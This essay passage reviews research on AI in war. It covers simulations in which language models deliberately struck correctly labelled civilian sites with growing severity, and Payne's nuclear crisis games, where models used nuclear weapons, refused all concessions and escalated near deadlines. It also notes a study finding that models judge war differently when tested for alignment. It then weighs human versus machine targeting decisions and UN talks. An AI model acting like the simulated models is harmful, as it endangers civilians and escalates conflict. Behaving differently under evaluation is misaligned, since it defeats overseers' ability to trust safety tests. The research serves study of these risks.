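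The target list correctly labelled the civilian sites, including the hospital, so none of the strikes on them was a case of mistaken identity. The experiment therefore measured willingness to attack civilians, as the Army's surveys in Iraq did, rather than the ability to recognise them. The correct labels also make this failure unusually easy to prevent, because a simple rule like those in Arkin's ethical governor would have blocked every one of these strikes. The rule would not have helped if someone had wrongly labelled a school as a naval base.

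The strikes also grew more harmful as the simulated wars went on. Drinkall assigned each civilian and dual-use target a rough death toll based on three historical attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the models' chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Exhaustion and grief are natural explanations for why soldiers in Iraq reported more misconduct as their tours lengthened, but the models had neither. The models read a summary of each turn's attacks before choosing the next ones, so they may have been responding to earlier attacks with more violence.

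Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. No people played the same game, so the results cannot show whether human commanders would have done better. All three models are out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about the models that armies could use now.

### Nuclear crises without fear

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war.

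| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is misleading on its own because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent accidents and unauthorised attacks. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began that way, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini's one all-out war was deliberate and came by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike.

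In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Models that were losing did sometimes reduce the violence.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with deadlines. In open-ended games it was so passive that it lost every time, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of them. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the games. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a broad nuclear campaign just before the deadline, describing it as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident in the simulation turned this into all-out war. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

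A model with no body or life to lose behaved much as a panicking person might under such pressure, because defeat was about to become final. This counts against the idea that a decision-maker without fear will be restrained, since an instruction to win can lead to violence even when fear is removed as a motive.

Fear may even have helped keep leaders from using nuclear weapons. The frightened police officers in the Dutch experiments shot sooner because the danger was in front of them and shooting could end it. A president who fears nuclear war has the opposite incentive, because firing first may start one. The games can't test whether fear restrains leaders in this way, because no frightened people played them.

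Payne makes a weak comparison in calling the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. Real leaders knew that millions would die, while the models were playing roles in a game that somebody had to win, and some scenarios specified that they would lose their allies if they backed down. A better comparison is an earlier study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a crisis between the United States and China to both national security experts and language models, which were even older than the ones Payne tested. By Payne's account, those models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in the scenario affected them strongly.

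Researchers have continued testing newer models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the work from escalation to nuclear proliferation and arms control, where concessions are normal. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises a problem for all such experiments. If a model judges war one way in a safety test and another way elsewhere, a reassuring score may not predict what it would advise in a command post.

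These tests also used ordinary commercial models, which an army would probably adapt for its own purposes. That could make them more restrained or less. Unlike Arkin's governor, a language model can reproduce the behaviour of angry or frightened people without feeling anything, because it learned from human writing, which is full of threats, revenge and leaders who refuse to back down.

### Whether a machine should inform the decision or make it

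Ray Ramos would let machines do the first but not the second, at least in close combat on the ground. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through the mountains of Khowst in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers (Ramos, 2026, *We Shot the Wrong People*). He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

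Ramos accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented this, but he still thinks letting a machine decide would be a mistake. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. Soldiers use context and social cues to work out what such people intend. Ramos argues that a machine only compares pixels with patterns it has learned, and that more data or computing power will not give it judgement. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things they could misidentify.

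The story supports the first half of his argument better than the second. Ramos used his judgement that day, with elite soldiers and every advantage he could ask for, and it failed because all his sources agreed and were wrong. This shows how much he needed independent information, but not that a person would use it better than a machine. His argument about the child is stronger, because the published tests of recognition software leave out intentions. His exception for the sky needs a limit, though, because the Vincennes shot down an airliner and Patriots shot down friendly jets in airspace that was visually simple but full of aircraft nobody should have attacked.

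David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues the opposite in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He expects responsibly designed weapons in the hands of experienced operators to comply with the laws of war and also make the use of force more ethical, which would serve the aims of the people who want to ban them. Heller's comparison with real soldiers supports him, and Ramos's mistake is a good example of how real soldiers act.

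The strongest version of this case adds two arguments to Arkin's point that a machine need not fire early to save itself. First, engineers can test the same software on thousands of recorded scenes before anyone uses it and correct any error they find in every copy, whereas each new platoon leader has to learn for himself. Second, in a war with heavy jamming, the alternative to an autonomous drone may be an artillery barrage or a minefield rather than a careful pilot. Neither a barrage nor a minefield distinguishes a tank from a tractor, so even a drone that understood nothing about a farmer would be much safer for him if it attacked only tanks.

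This argument depends on the word "responsibly". The Bakhmut drones' engineer said they attacked whatever they detected, and nobody has published test results for weapons that do better. Every copy also repeats a fault until someone discovers it. But the comparison with artillery is serious, and Ramos does not answer it, because he compares the machine with a soldier who is present and able to look.

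Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a person in the decision gives only an illusion of oversight, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. The experiments on AI advice suggest that he overstates the problem. West Point cadets who could see an aircraft for themselves seldom followed wrong advice about it. A drone pilot with a clear picture and a few seconds to spare is in a similar position, but a pilot whose screen has gone blank can't check the machine's advice.

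Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic object to comparing error rates at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, they argue that it does not matter whether a machine decides as a person does. They want scrutiny of the fact that it takes over a role that people believed required human judgement. Lower casualties would not answer this objection or the argument from dignity.

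A 2026 monograph from the US Army War College urges the Pentagon to define what appropriate human judgement means throughout an engagement, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after switching on an autonomous weapon. At Bakhmut, that would have meant examining how the planners knew that only enemy soldiers were in the field, and how long they could rely on that knowledge. This is sensible for a short attack on a small area at the front, but it offers less protection if the weapon searches for hours, because civilians may enter the area after a person last checked it.

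On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to work out the elements of a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to binding rules, which about 100 countries wanted and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).
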